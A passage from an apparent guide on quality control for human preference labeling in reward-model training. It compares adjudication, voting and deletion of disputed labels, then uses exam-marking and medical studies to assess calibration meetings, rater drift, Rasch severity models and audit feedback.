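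All three methods were highly repeatable, with weighted kappas above 0.8, and the vote had the highest, though repeatable grades aren't necessarily correct. The vote left 11% of images ungradable, compared with 1.5% for each of the other methods. Domalpally and colleagues recommended adjudication because it combined high agreement with little lost data. If they left the ungradable images out of the kappa, the vote may have scored well partly because it excluded difficult cases.

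### Disputes with known answers

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had workers on Mechanical Turk decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Official labeling guidelines determined the right answer for 25 of the sentences.

The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter. The workers argued their case in a text chat over two rounds, and then each chose a final answer privately. They could also call the dispute irresolvable. Smaller groups of workers reconsidered their answers without talking, some after learning who had disagreed with them and others with no new information.

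Individual workers became more accurate after a discussion. Taking a second look or learning that others disagreed didn't measurably help, although each of those conditions had only about 25 participants. So the improvement probably came from hearing reasons. But the experiment doesn't show that discussion gives better labels than a vote, because a vote can also be more accurate than the individual voters.

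Schaekermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that does make this comparison. Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for the opposite answer and let them reconsider, without live conversation. The resulting labels were better than independent labels at several budget levels. This is stronger evidence for adjudication than the eye studies, because the task had known answers and the comparison accounted for cost. It is also narrower, since the workers were applying a written definition to single sentences.

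The 2018 study included a second task, deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic, to find out which disputes people can settle. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group blamed taste, the odds of settling the dispute were about one-ninth of those for a similar group in which nobody did. Once the researchers allowed for these reasons, the task made no clear difference to whether groups agreed.

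Groups that started with a two-to-one split ended with the original majority's answer about half the time, so dissenters didn't simply give in. Surprisingly, groups in which one person did most of the writing were more likely to agree, and more likely to be right when they did. Groups whose members thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to settle on a wrong answer. A preference team could send such disputes to a specialist instead of asking the same labelers to keep talking.

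### Whether experts agree on the answer

A senior ruling is most useful if another senior person would have ruled the same way. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. In some of these cases, one expert probably chose a tie and the other a winner. Even so, if a team had asked one expert to settle a comparison, the other would have ruled differently about half the time.

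Jha also looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers and experts reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The 2,885 were probably among the easier comparisons, so the groups may differ more often on the rest.

The 9.2% is weak evidence that experts have a different standard from crowd workers, because chance could produce a similar figure. Suppose all four people have the same standard, choose independently and are each right 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, when the members of each pair agree with each other, the two pairs will pick opposite winners 11% of the time. The 9.2% does show that agreement between two people, even two experts, isn't enough to settle a comparison.

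A second dataset, MT-Bench, is closer to the case of researchers overruling the people they hire, because the researchers who built it and the experts they recruited judged some of the same comparisons. Neither group was split on 246 of these comparisons, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246.

In Jha's study, three AI judges agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers more often than with its experts. On the main planned measure, which used all the comparisons, the gap was 2 to 4 percentage points, and for two of the judges it could have been due to chance. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 points on comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places. The cause is unclear. The judges may have learned crowd workers' tastes in training, or the experts' labels may have been less consistent and therefore harder to match.

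Disagreements between experts and crowd workers matter less if a team only wants to rank a few models. Expert and crowd labels put the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because most of the differences canceled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would change rank. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it benefits less from this canceling.

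### What happens to settled comparisons

The simplest use of a ruling is to replace the disputed label in the training data. But adjudicated labels are expensive, and they may be more useful for checking a model than for training it. Krause and colleagues trained their AI system on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used the specialists' consensus on another 3,737 photographs to choose the system's settings, and kept a separate set for the final test.

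Scoring against the consensus, the better answer key, made the new system's improvement over the older one look larger. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the new system scored 0.986 at detecting moderate or worse disease against both the vote and the consensus. The older system scored 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the consensus. The researchers didn't test whether training on consensus grades would also help.

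An answer key from a discussion can be too strict for testing labelers. Working alone, the three specialists each missed 18% to 26% of the moderate or worse cases that the group later agreed on. All three would have failed a screening test made up of only those cases if the pass mark had been 87%, as it was in Meta's test for Llama 2 labelers. A team that uses adjudicated comparisons to audit labelers should first find out how well good labelers do on them without discussion.

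A ruling can also lead to a clearer guideline. During the eye study, the team learned that some specialists assessing a related condition were counting fatty deposits within two disc-widths of the center of vision, instead of the protocol's limit of one. The team then rechecked every photograph that the mistake might have affected.

Teams can mark a dispute without settling it. In *SAFETUTORS*, 57 of 1,500 items passed the scientific check but seemed not to fit their assigned risk. The senior researcher removed the 21 that were badly constructed and kept the other 36, flagged as fitting more than one category. Users of the data can then decide whether to include them.

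Many projects delete disputed comparisons instead of adjudicating them. *Omni-Reward* lost 15% of its comparisons to disagreement. Judging by the 3,725 that remained, that was about 900, or one in five of those with a usable criterion. Zhao and colleagues adjudicated disputes in their human-labeled benchmark, but deleted disputed pairs from the data used to train an AI judge. They kept a training pair only if three AI models reached the same verdict and swapping the order of the reports didn't change it. Deletion makes sense when new pairs are cheap, but it leaves few close comparisons for training the judge.

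### Why agreement looks better afterwards

Deletion and discussion both raise a project's agreement figures, even if the original labeling was no more careful. In the earlier example, a labeler and a reviewer agree on 74 of 100 comparisons. The table shows what the team could report, depending on how it handled the 26 disputes.

| What the team does | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the first answers | 74% | 0.48 |
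| Deletes 20 disputes | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| Has the pair discuss the disputes and settle 20 | 94% | 0.88 |

The first answers are the same in every row. OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion. That figure belongs with the last row, so it isn't comparable with the 73% agreement they reached working alone.

*Omni-Reward* reports agreement of 0.701 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. It doesn't say whether this includes the deleted samples, so the figure is hard to compare with those from other projects. Hazra and colleagues give kappas of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69 for the three stages of checking, and separately report that 91.3% of items had consistent labels after adjudication. Their figures show more clearly how much people agreed at first and how much the later steps contributed.

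### Three ways to settle the goldfish dispute

Suppose three labelers compare the goldfish poems. Two prefer the looser verse for its imagery. The third prefers the rhyming poem because the looser one repeats the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The reward model currently scores the poems equally. The table shows how each decision would change the gap between their scores.

| Decision | Effect on the reward model |
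| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Pushes toward the looser poem, 0.50 |
| Researcher rules that myths count as errors | Pushes toward the rhyming poem, 0.50 |
| Deletion | No push |

A soft label that recorded the two-to-one split would push toward the looser poem with a strength of only 0.17.

If the rule about factual errors covers poems, the vote discards a real problem that only the third labeler noticed. If it doesn't, the researcher has overruled two readers on a matter of taste. Deleting the item avoids both mistakes, but then the reward model learns nothing about myths in poems. Collecting more data won't fill that gap if the team deletes every such dispute.

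If the researcher adds a mistaken ruling to the guidelines for every labeler, it can do much more damage than a mistaken vote, which affects only this comparison. Before adding a ruling, the team could ask a second researcher to judge the poems without seeing the first decision. If the two researchers disagree, they should discuss what the guidelines are meant to achieve before asking labelers to follow either decision.

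## Whether calibration meetings keep raters consistent

A ruling that popular myths count as errors only helps if every labeler applies it the same way. One labeler might mark down any poem that mentions a goldfish's three-second memory, while another might excuse it if a character says it. Teams try to reduce such differences with calibration sessions, in which raters judge the same items and discuss their disagreements so that they apply one standard. They repeat the sessions to prevent drift, a gradual change in the standard that a rater or a team applies. Exam boards have long held similar meetings for essay markers, and their researchers have tested whether the meetings work.

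### A session step by step

Procedures vary, but a complete session goes roughly like this:

1. The moderator chooses items, including some clear comparisons and some on which labelers have recently disagreed.
2. Everyone judges the items alone and writes down a reason.
3. The moderator reveals all the answers at once, so that nobody can change an answer to match a senior colleague's.
4. The group discusses the disagreements and decides how the guidelines apply.
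5. Somebody records the interpretation, such as "a myth counts as an error even if a character says it".
6. Labelers judge new items alone. If they only repeated the old ones, they might simply remember the answers.

The first step can shift the standard by itself. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes an experiment with examiners of GCSE English, an exam for 16-year-olds in England. The mark scheme divided the scale into bands, each with a written description. One group received sample scripts from the middle of each band, another from the bottom, and a third received none. The groups were equally accurate, but the one with mid-band samples marked more strictly. Perhaps examiners who had seen only solid examples of a band put borderline scripts in the band below. Similarly, labelers who see only obvious examples of "much better" may become reluctant to use that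 grade.

In *PLLuM*, the Polish project whose senior annotators spot-checked every batch, new annotators judged 100 items with agreed answers. They then received individual reports and attended group debriefings about errors and edge cases. Only those who agreed often enough with the expert labels could start live work. This procedure compares annotators with an expert standard as well as with one another. If the final decision used the same 100 items, some annotators may have passed by remembering the answers.

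A smaller example comes from the software company Salesforce. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three people rated recordings of customer-support calls with an AI voice agent, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. Each person first rated the same five recordings alone. The three then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and settle how to interpret the criteria, and they kept informal notes of their decisions. They went on to rate the main set of 209 recordings without another test.

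The raters still had different standards afterwards. One rater's scores for clarity of speech averaged 3.74 and another's averaged 4.85 for the same recordings. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between −0.15 and 0.08 on all eight qualities.

Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the many scores near the top of the scale, which leave little variation to measure. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't explain the disagreement about audio quality during interruptions, where scores averaged only 3.2 and all three raters were within a point of one another on just 18% of recordings. Five practice recordings may have been too few for the raters to settle how to apply eight criteria. The meeting may also have improved agreement but still left large gaps. Its effect is unknown because nobody measured agreement on comparable recordings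 before and after it.

The same study shows why the test in step 6 needs ordinary items. For audio clarity, the average correlation between two raters' rankings was 0.47 across all recordings, but 0.07 without the 57 clips that the team had deliberately damaged. A test made up of obvious flaws would have made these raters look far more consistent than they were on normal calls.

### How exam boards align markers

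Essay marking is much like preference labeling. In both, many people have to apply one standard, set by a few senior people, to work that has no answer key. Exam boards use several tools besides meetings to keep markers consistent.

Benchmark essays are scripts that senior examiners have already marked, usually with an explanation of each mark. They show new markers what a given score looks like. Qualifying sets are further scripts with agreed marks, used to test markers. *Online standardisation*, published by the British government, describes a practice phase in which examiners can see the right mark and the reasons for it. Their marking in the qualification phase that follows decides whether they can begin live work.

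Once live marking starts, a team leader re-marks some of each examiner's scripts, or the board hides scripts with agreed marks among the ordinary ones. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, raters who do badly on the hidden scripts may be retrained, have their work rescored or lose the job. Boards that reuse a question can also have this year's markers rescore last year's answers to check whether the standard has changed.

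### Tests of the meeting itself

A meeting may not add much when raters already have written explanations and individual feedback. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010) randomly assigned 24 psychology examiners, half of them new to examining, to training with or without a meeting. Everyone marked practice answers at home, then opened a sealed envelope containing a team leader's marks and explanations, and later discussed some of their marking with the team leader by phone. The meeting groups also discussed one set of practice answers in Cambridge, while the others went through that set at home using the written explanations.

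All the examiners marked matched batches of students' answers before and after the training. Raikes and colleagues measured how far each mark was from the team leader's. They included similar questions that the training had not covered to see whether its effects carried over.

| Questions | Effect of adding the meeting |
| --- | --- |
| Two-mark questions, covered in training | Slightly more accurate |
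| Four-mark question, covered | No overall difference, but worse for new examiners |
| Essays, covered | No overall difference, but new examiners improved more without it |
| Similar two-mark questions, not covered | No overall difference |
| Similar four-mark question, not covered | Very slightly more accurate |
| Similar essays, not covered | Less improvement |

Accuracy improved in almost every case, with or without the meeting. The exception was the four-mark question covered in training, on which marking became less accurate. Accuracy also improved on questions that the training had not covered, so the examiners seem to have learned something general. Practice may account for some of the improvement, though, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

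The meeting made little difference, even though the two team leaders who ran it also supplied the marks that defined accuracy, which gave it an advantage. However, the essays were factual and the mark scheme was strict. Discussion may be more useful when the written rules leave more to the rater's judgment, as they do for many preference comparisons.

Greatorex and colleagues report a second experiment, with 45 examiners of GCSE History. In one group, the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. Another group worked out an interpretation together, and a third had no meeting. Agreement afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group had the mark scheme and sample scripts (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, *What makes marking reliable?*, 2004). The examiners had also marked a related paper that summer, so many of them probably shared a standard already.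 With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from meeting.

The examiners valued the meetings highly. In a survey after the experiment, 35 of them rated the usefulness of meetings at 6.25 out of 7 on average, the same as the mark scheme. Those who had not attended one gave an average of 6.6, compared with 5.9 for those who had, although this difference could be due to chance. One examiner reported marking "more consistently and with more confidence after the meeting". A labeling team could therefore be misled if it judges its sessions by how labelers feel afterwards.

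Newcomers may benefit more from calibration meetings than experienced raters do. Raikes and colleagues describe an earlier study of mathematics and physics marking that compared experienced examiners with graduates who had never taught or examined. On the questions that were hardest to mark, a meeting improved the graduates' accuracy much more than the examiners'. The study didn't compare the meeting with other kinds of training, so written explanations might have helped the graduates just as much. Still, labelers on a team with high turnover are more like these graduates than like the History examiners.

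### Measuring a severe rater

Training seems to be better at making each rater consistent than at making raters alike. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking describes a practical exam in preparing tissue slides for the microscope, where judges differed significantly in severity even after spending three hours reviewing the criteria. The researchers concluded that judges "cannot be trained, cajoled or coerced" into equal severity. In another study, covering ten years of exams, judges kept their own level of leniency even though they retrained before each session.

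If a rater's severity is stable, an exam board can measure it and correct for it. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model. In its simplest form, for a pass or a fail, it is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j$$

where $P$ is the probability of a pass, $\theta_n$ is the ability of candidate $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. Suppose three candidates answer a question of difficulty 0. An average rater has a severity of 0 and a severe one has a severity of 1.

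| Candidate's ability | Average rater passes | Severe rater passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% |

The severe rater affects candidates near the borderline most. Once the board knows this rater's severity is 1, it can give more credit for a pass from them.

For a scale with more than two scores, the model applies a similar formula to each step up the scale:

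$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of score $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of getting from score $k-1$ to score $k$. The raters don't all have to mark the same scripts, but some scripts must have marks from more than one rater. Otherwise the board can't tell a severe rater from one who happened to receive weak scripts.

In preference comparisons, this kind of severity cancels out. A labeler who thinks less of both goldfish poems than everyone else does can still see the same difference between them. Taking the same $\lambda_j$ from both poems' scores leaves the gap unchanged, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. But labelers can still differ in their liking for some feature, such as length. A team could estimate this by adding a term:

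$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = r_A - r_B + b_j x$$

where $x$ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer, and $b_j$ is labeler $j$'s extra liking for length. If $b_j$ is 0.5 and the responses are equally good, this labeler picks the longer one 62% of the time. If a calibration session on length worked, the labelers' values of $b_j$ should move toward whatever the guidelines call for.

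These models only measure raters relative to one another. If every rater becomes one unit more severe and every candidate becomes one unit better, all the probabilities stay the same. A team that grows stricter together therefore produces the same marks as a steady team with weaker candidates. Similarly, if all the labelers come to like long responses, the reward model can give long responses higher scores. To detect such a shift, a team has to compare its current judgments with an outside reference, such as earlier labels on the same items.

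### How much raters drift

A single correction for severity also assumes that each rater's severity stays constant. Meadows and Billington describe a study by Congdon and McQueen that tested this. Sixteen examiners marked pieces of writing over seven days and re-marked the first day's scripts at the end. Ten of them were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. If nobody had changed, a test at the usual 5% level would have flagged about one examiner.

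Other studies found that individual raters change over time. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analyzed the marking of an American high school literature exam. Some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the score categories. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that a rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted those in the next. Meadows and Billington report that about 20% of raters on an oral exam in a health profession changed a great deal between years.

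Average severity changes much less. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) analyzes checks on the markers of a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England. On the longer writing task, average severity did not change significantly. On the shorter one, experienced markers became more lenient by a quarter of a mark over five checks, and new markers by half a mark. Both groups had started out too severe, so the change brought them closer to the experts' marks. The markers knew they could lose their jobs over the checks, and they may have been less careful on ordinary scripts.

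*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) also found little change in accuracy during the marking of national exams in England. A summary by the scoring company Measurement Inc., *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, reports that drift had a total effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

These results are compatible if individual raters drift in different directions and their drifts mostly cancel out. A reward model trained on many labelers' choices would also average out much of this drift. But drift shared by the whole team would not cancel out, and a calibration session could cause it by teaching everyone the same new interpretation.

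Drift can also make raters more alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods and found that raters drifted toward the mean. Some of this apparent drift may be due to chance, because the raters who look most severe in the first period tend to include some who only seem severe by chance. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether telling table leaders about drift would reduce it, but the comparison failed, apparently because the leaders' influence spread to the groups meant to receive no feedback.

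A check that finds no drift may have been too small to detect it. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested detection methods on simulated ratings with known changes in the raters. The methods worked well for some kinds of change, such as a growing tendency to use extreme scores, if the change was at least moderate. But the methods were more likely than not to detect practice or fatigue effects only if those effects were very large.

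### Rescoring old work

The most direct way to check for drift is to have current raters judge old items again and compare their answers with the original ones. However, the way a team selects the old items can make standards appear to have drifted when they haven't.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give an extreme example in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Responses can score 1 or 2, and each has an even chance of either score when rescored, regardless of its original score. If the team selects 90 responses that scored 2 and 10 that scored 1 for rescoring, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the raters seem to have become stricter. If it selects 20 that scored 2 and 80 that scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the raters seem more lenient, even though they behave the same way in both cases.

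A preference team could make the same mistake when checking whether labelers still prefer long answers. Suppose it selects 100 old comparisons in which the labeler chose the longer response, and today's labelers choose the shorter one in 27 of them. Those 27 changes could reflect ordinary disagreement rather than a shift in taste toward brevity. Two labelers working in the same week might have differed just as often, and any disagreement in this sample has to favor the shorter response.

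Donoghue and Sgammato address this by grouping responses according to the score the first rater gave them. Within each group, they compare the scores a second rater gave at the time with the scores given today, then combine the results across groups. The preference team would likewise need to know how often a second labeler chose the shorter response at the time. If that happened in 27 out of 100 comparisons both then and now, there is no sign of drift. If it happened in 27 then and happens in 40 now, the difference is just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

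The team therefore needs a second label on some comparisons from the start of the project. If it collects only one label per comparison, it can't find out later how much its labelers would have disagreed at the time.

### Changing labelers or changing models

Preference teams judge material that changes quickly, a problem essay markers mostly avoid. Labelers compare responses from the current assistant, which improves every few weeks, so a change in their choices may come from the responses rather than the labelers.

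Labelers can agree less often even when they haven't changed, because the responses they compare have become closer in quality. Suppose the better response in every comparison leads by two points on the reward model's scale. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each labeler picks it 88% of the time, so two labelers agree 79% of the time if their choices are independent. If a later version of the assistant rarely writes a bad response and the typical lead falls to one point, each labeler picks the better response 73% of the time, and two labelers agree only 61% of the time. A manager who watched only the agreement rate might wrongly blame the labelers and call a calibration meeting.

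A new model can also make labelers' preferences appear to change. If its best answers happen to be long, labelers will choose long responses more often even if they care no more about length than before.

To check whether raters' standards change over time, teams keep part of the material constant. In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI put the same kind of comparison in most batches and found that labelers' preference rate stayed constant over time, within noise. Because the comparisons were of the same kind throughout, this is good evidence against a large shift in the team's standard.

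The more comparisons such a check includes, the smaller the shift it can detect. If labelers prefer one side 60% of the time, the margin of error is about ten points either way for a batch with 100 of these comparisons, and about three points for a batch with 1,000. The rate can also stay flat while labelers change in ways that don't affect that kind of comparison. For example, if both sides are equally accurate, labelers could stop checking facts without changing the rate. To detect that change, a team would have to include comparisons in which one response contains an error.

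The constant comparisons also help interpret a fall in agreement. If agreement falls on the new model's responses but not on the constant ones, the new responses are probably harder to tell apart. If it falls on both, the labelers or the guidelines have probably changed.

Even constant material isn't perfectly neutral, because people judge an item partly by what they have just seen. In one experiment that Meadows and Billington describe, student teachers gave average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Later experiments warned markers about the effect or gave them model essays, but neither removed it. A labeler who has spent the morning rating a much better assistant's responses may find an old response worse than before. This should affect choices between two old responses less than individual scores, since both responses would seem worse.

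### Agreeing without judging better

Critics of calibration sessions argue that they can teach raters to agree without improving their judgment. The best evidence for this is *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed the training of 567 examiners for A-levels, the exams English students take at 18. The examiners attended a one-day meeting for their exam paper, where they sat in teams of about five with a supervisor and discussed sample scripts for which the principal examiner had already set the correct marks. Afterwards, everyone assigned to the same exam paper marked the same five test scripts.

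How far an examiner's marks were from the correct ones depended more on the team than on the individual. Of the variation that the type of mark scheme couldn't explain, differences between teams accounted for 16%, and differences between examiners within a team for 6%. Most of the rest came from how particular examiners reacted to particular scripts. Baird and colleagues conclude that discussion led teams to form separate standards, even though they all had the same official marks. They had no information about the examiners' backgrounds, so some teams may have had stronger members.

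The supervisors' own checks partly hid the pattern. For these checks, each supervisor re-marked five ordinary scripts from every examiner in the team, with the examiner's marks visible. The variation between teams was less than half as large, and the variation between examiners within a team was almost twice as large. A supervisor who shares the team's standard has trouble noticing when the standard is wrong, and may blame individuals instead. Labeling teams could reduce this risk by mixing people from different teams in each session and having another team's reviewer check the results.

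The table shows why higher agreement after a session doesn't necessarily mean that labelers have become more accurate. They start out right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both sessions raise agreement, but one does so by improving their judgment, while the other only teaches them a shared shortcut, so they all give the same answer and are still right 75% of the time.

| | Two labelers agree | One labeler is right | Majority of three is right |
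| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the session | 63% | 75% | 84% |
| After learning to judge better | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| After learning a shared shortcut | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The shortcut removed the benefit of voting, so a bad session can do more harm to a project that buys several labels per comparison than to one that buys a single label.

To tell the two sessions apart, a team needs new items and answers that don't come from the attendees. For factual accuracy, it could use pairs in which one response contains a known error. For the developer's own rules, it could use labels from researchers who judged the items separately and didn't attend the session. The design used by Raikes and colleagues would suit this well. A random half of the labelers would attend the session, the other half would read the same explanations, and both groups would take a test before and after. Another test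 a few weeks later would show whether any improvement lasted.

Such a test has to be fairly large. Suppose labelers are right 75% of the time after reading the explanations and 80% after a session. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the team would need about 1,100 test judgments in each group, or 55 from each of 20 labelers. It would need more judgments if the labelers in each group differed much in skill, although comparing each person with their own earlier score would offset some of that increase.

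Comparisons that depend entirely on taste have no outside standard, but a team can check what its labelers learned from a calibration session. After a session about the goldfish poems, labelers should agree more often on whether a line breaks the rule about myths. If they also start to agree that rhyming poems are better, though the guidelines don't mention rhyme, they have probably picked up somebody's personal taste.

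## Whether feedback from audits improves labeling

Calibration sessions train labelers as a group, while audits can train them individually, but only if someone tells them what the audit found. Teams have to decide separately whether to share those findings, because they can accept or reject a batch without giving feedback.

### What the labeler gets back

Some teams send only a score, such as agreement with the reviewer on 82% of audited comparisons. Labelers can see from a score how they are doing, but not what to change. A corrected label identifies a mistake on one comparison, and a reason can help with others like it. If a labeler chose the looser of two goldfish poems and learns only that the rhyming one was correct, they may conclude that the reviewer likes rhyme. Including the reason, that popular myths count as errors even in verse, would prevent this misunderstanding.

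Slow feedback lets mistakes pile up. A labeler who judges 40 comparisons a day will finish another 200 before a weekly report arrives, perhaps with the same mistake in many of them. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, trainees sometimes saw the researchers' choice and reasons immediately, but a reviewer has to read live work before giving feedback on it.

Labelers may also want to give feedback themselves. Klie and colleagues list feedback to annotators separately from debriefing, in which annotators suggest how to improve the project's process, and a project can do either without the other.

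A labeler needs evidence to contest a correction, and that evidence can be hard to find in a long text. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project whose labelers compared summaries without reading the whole book. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the full book. Anyone who could see all the layers could trace an isolated fact back to the original text. A labeler could use them to check a reviewer's claim that a summary had invented a wedding.

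### NVIDIA's correction loop

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, give an unusually detailed account of a feedback loop. At NVIDIA, 12 labelers marked conversations with language models for risks such as threats or criminal planning. At least three people labeled each conversation. The loop had four parts:

1. Two or three times a week, the project leads took a random 15 of every 100 items that three labelers had finished and judged them again. They often checked 20 or 30.
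2. They sent each labeler corrections, with brief reasons that referred to the guidelines.
3. Between batches, labelers had at least one full workday to correct their own earlier labels. In training sessions, they learned to search for keywords, consult a sheet of frequent questions and reread items at random.
4. Every two weeks, or as needed, the leads held compulsory group training on common discrepancies.

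The self-correction day lets labelers apply each correction to their earlier labels. A labeler who learns how to treat a slang term for a drug, for example, can search for that term and fix every mistake with it, including those no lead saw. Labelers could not see one another's labels while doing this, so they couldn't copy the majority.

The team produced 86,736 labels, or about 7,200 per person. If the leads checked 15% of them, they would have reviewed over a thousand labels from each labeler, far more than they needed to judge someone's work.

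Labelers agreed with one another about 74% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether agreement rose as the corrections went out, and every labeler received them, so the effect of the feedback is unknown. NVIDIA kept the same routine for *Aegis2.0*, so the people running it presumably found it useful. The leads also had an easier job than a preference reviewer would, because they could usually point to a rule. Each risk category had a written definition, and labelers could mark unclear cases "Needs Caution".

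### Trials with doctors

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 292 randomized trials of audits with feedback in medicine. In a typical trial, somebody measured how often doctors followed a recommended practice, such as prescribing the right drug, and sent them the results.

The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points across the 177 trials that allowed a direct comparison between feedback and no feedback. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points. Earlier Cochrane reviews found larger improvements. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median of 7 points for the 2003 review, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* gives 4.3 points for a later one with 140 trials.

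Feedback tended to work better when it

- covered the individual's own work rather than a team's
- compared the person with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a respected colleague whom the person already knew
- allowed discussion, rather than arriving only in writing
- included a plan with specific advice.

Doctors who started out worse also improved more. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so they may have other causes. The reviews conflict on repeated feedback, which the 140-trial review linked to larger effects and Ivers and colleagues linked to smaller ones. Perhaps researchers repeat feedback most when a habit is hard to change.

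A medical trial can count prescriptions, and the recommended practice doesn't depend on who sends the feedback. In preference labeling, the reviewer often supplies both the corrections and the answers used to judge whether they worked. The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to written rules, such as marking down factual errors. Even there, the improvement would probably be modest. If a labeler follows such a rule 80% of the time, a typical gain of 2.7 percentage points would raise that to just under 83%.

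### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback can also make performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 comparisons and found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 66th percentile of people without feedback. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse, and chance alone can't explain this.

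In a later summary, *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback is riskier when it draws attention to the person rather than the task. Both praise and destructive criticism made feedback less effective, though positive and negative feedback had similar effects on average. Feedback helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who need it most may benefit least. It worked better alongside clear goals.

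Telling a new labeler that their accuracy is the lowest on the team could easily distract them from comparing two long responses. Advice to check quotations before choosing keeps their attention on the task.

This seems to conflict with the finding that comparisons with top performers helped doctors, but those comparisons may have helped by giving the doctors a clear goal. On a preference team, the top performer is often whoever agrees most with the reviewer, so telling others to match that person could teach them to imitate the reviewer.

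### Trials with crowd workers and essay markers

Labelers' working conditions are closer to those in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012). Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. In one group, an expert assessed each review against a checklist while the worker wrote the next, and the worker saw the assessment before starting the one after that. A second group assessed their own reviews with the same checklist, and a third got no feedback. The expert rated all the reviews without knowing which group they came from.

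| | People who started | People analyzed | Average rating out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 67 | 49 | 5.69 |
| Self-assessment | 67 | 20 | 6.35 |
| Expert feedback | 73 | 36 | 6.01 |

Self-assessment and expert assessment both worked better than no feedback, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Self-assessment took none of the expert's time, which is encouraging for routines like NVIDIA's self-correction day. But workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so such ratings are unsuitable for measuring quality.

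The table also shows why the result is uncertain. Dow and colleagues excluded 25 people from the two assessment groups who quit before the assessments could affect their work. The group without feedback had no such cutoff, so its early quitters stayed in the analysis. If people who quit early tend to write worse reviews, the exclusions alone could make assessment look helpful. The prospect of assessment may also have driven away weaker workers. Other crowd workers who rated the reviews saw no clear difference between the groups.

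Writing a review also differs from choosing between two responses. A writer can improve a review by adding the checklist items it lacks, but a labeler can't use a checklist to decide which of two good poems is better.

Essay marking is a closer parallel to preference labeling, but the evidence from it is limited. Hoskens and Wilson's comparison failed, and every examiner in Raikes and colleagues' experiment got individual feedback, so the experiment can't show what the feedback added.

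### Paying labelers by their audit results

Feedback won't help much if a labeler finds it easier to guess. A company can make care worthwhile by tying pay to the audit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a principal–agent model, in which one party pays another whose effort it can't see. The labeler chooses what share $\eta$ of comparisons to judge carefully, and a larger share takes more effort. The labeler gives an honest preference on those comparisons and flips a coin on the rest.

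The company can check the work in two ways. An expert can label some of the same comparisons, or the labeler can judge some comparisons twice. Either way, the probability that a check produces matching answers is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

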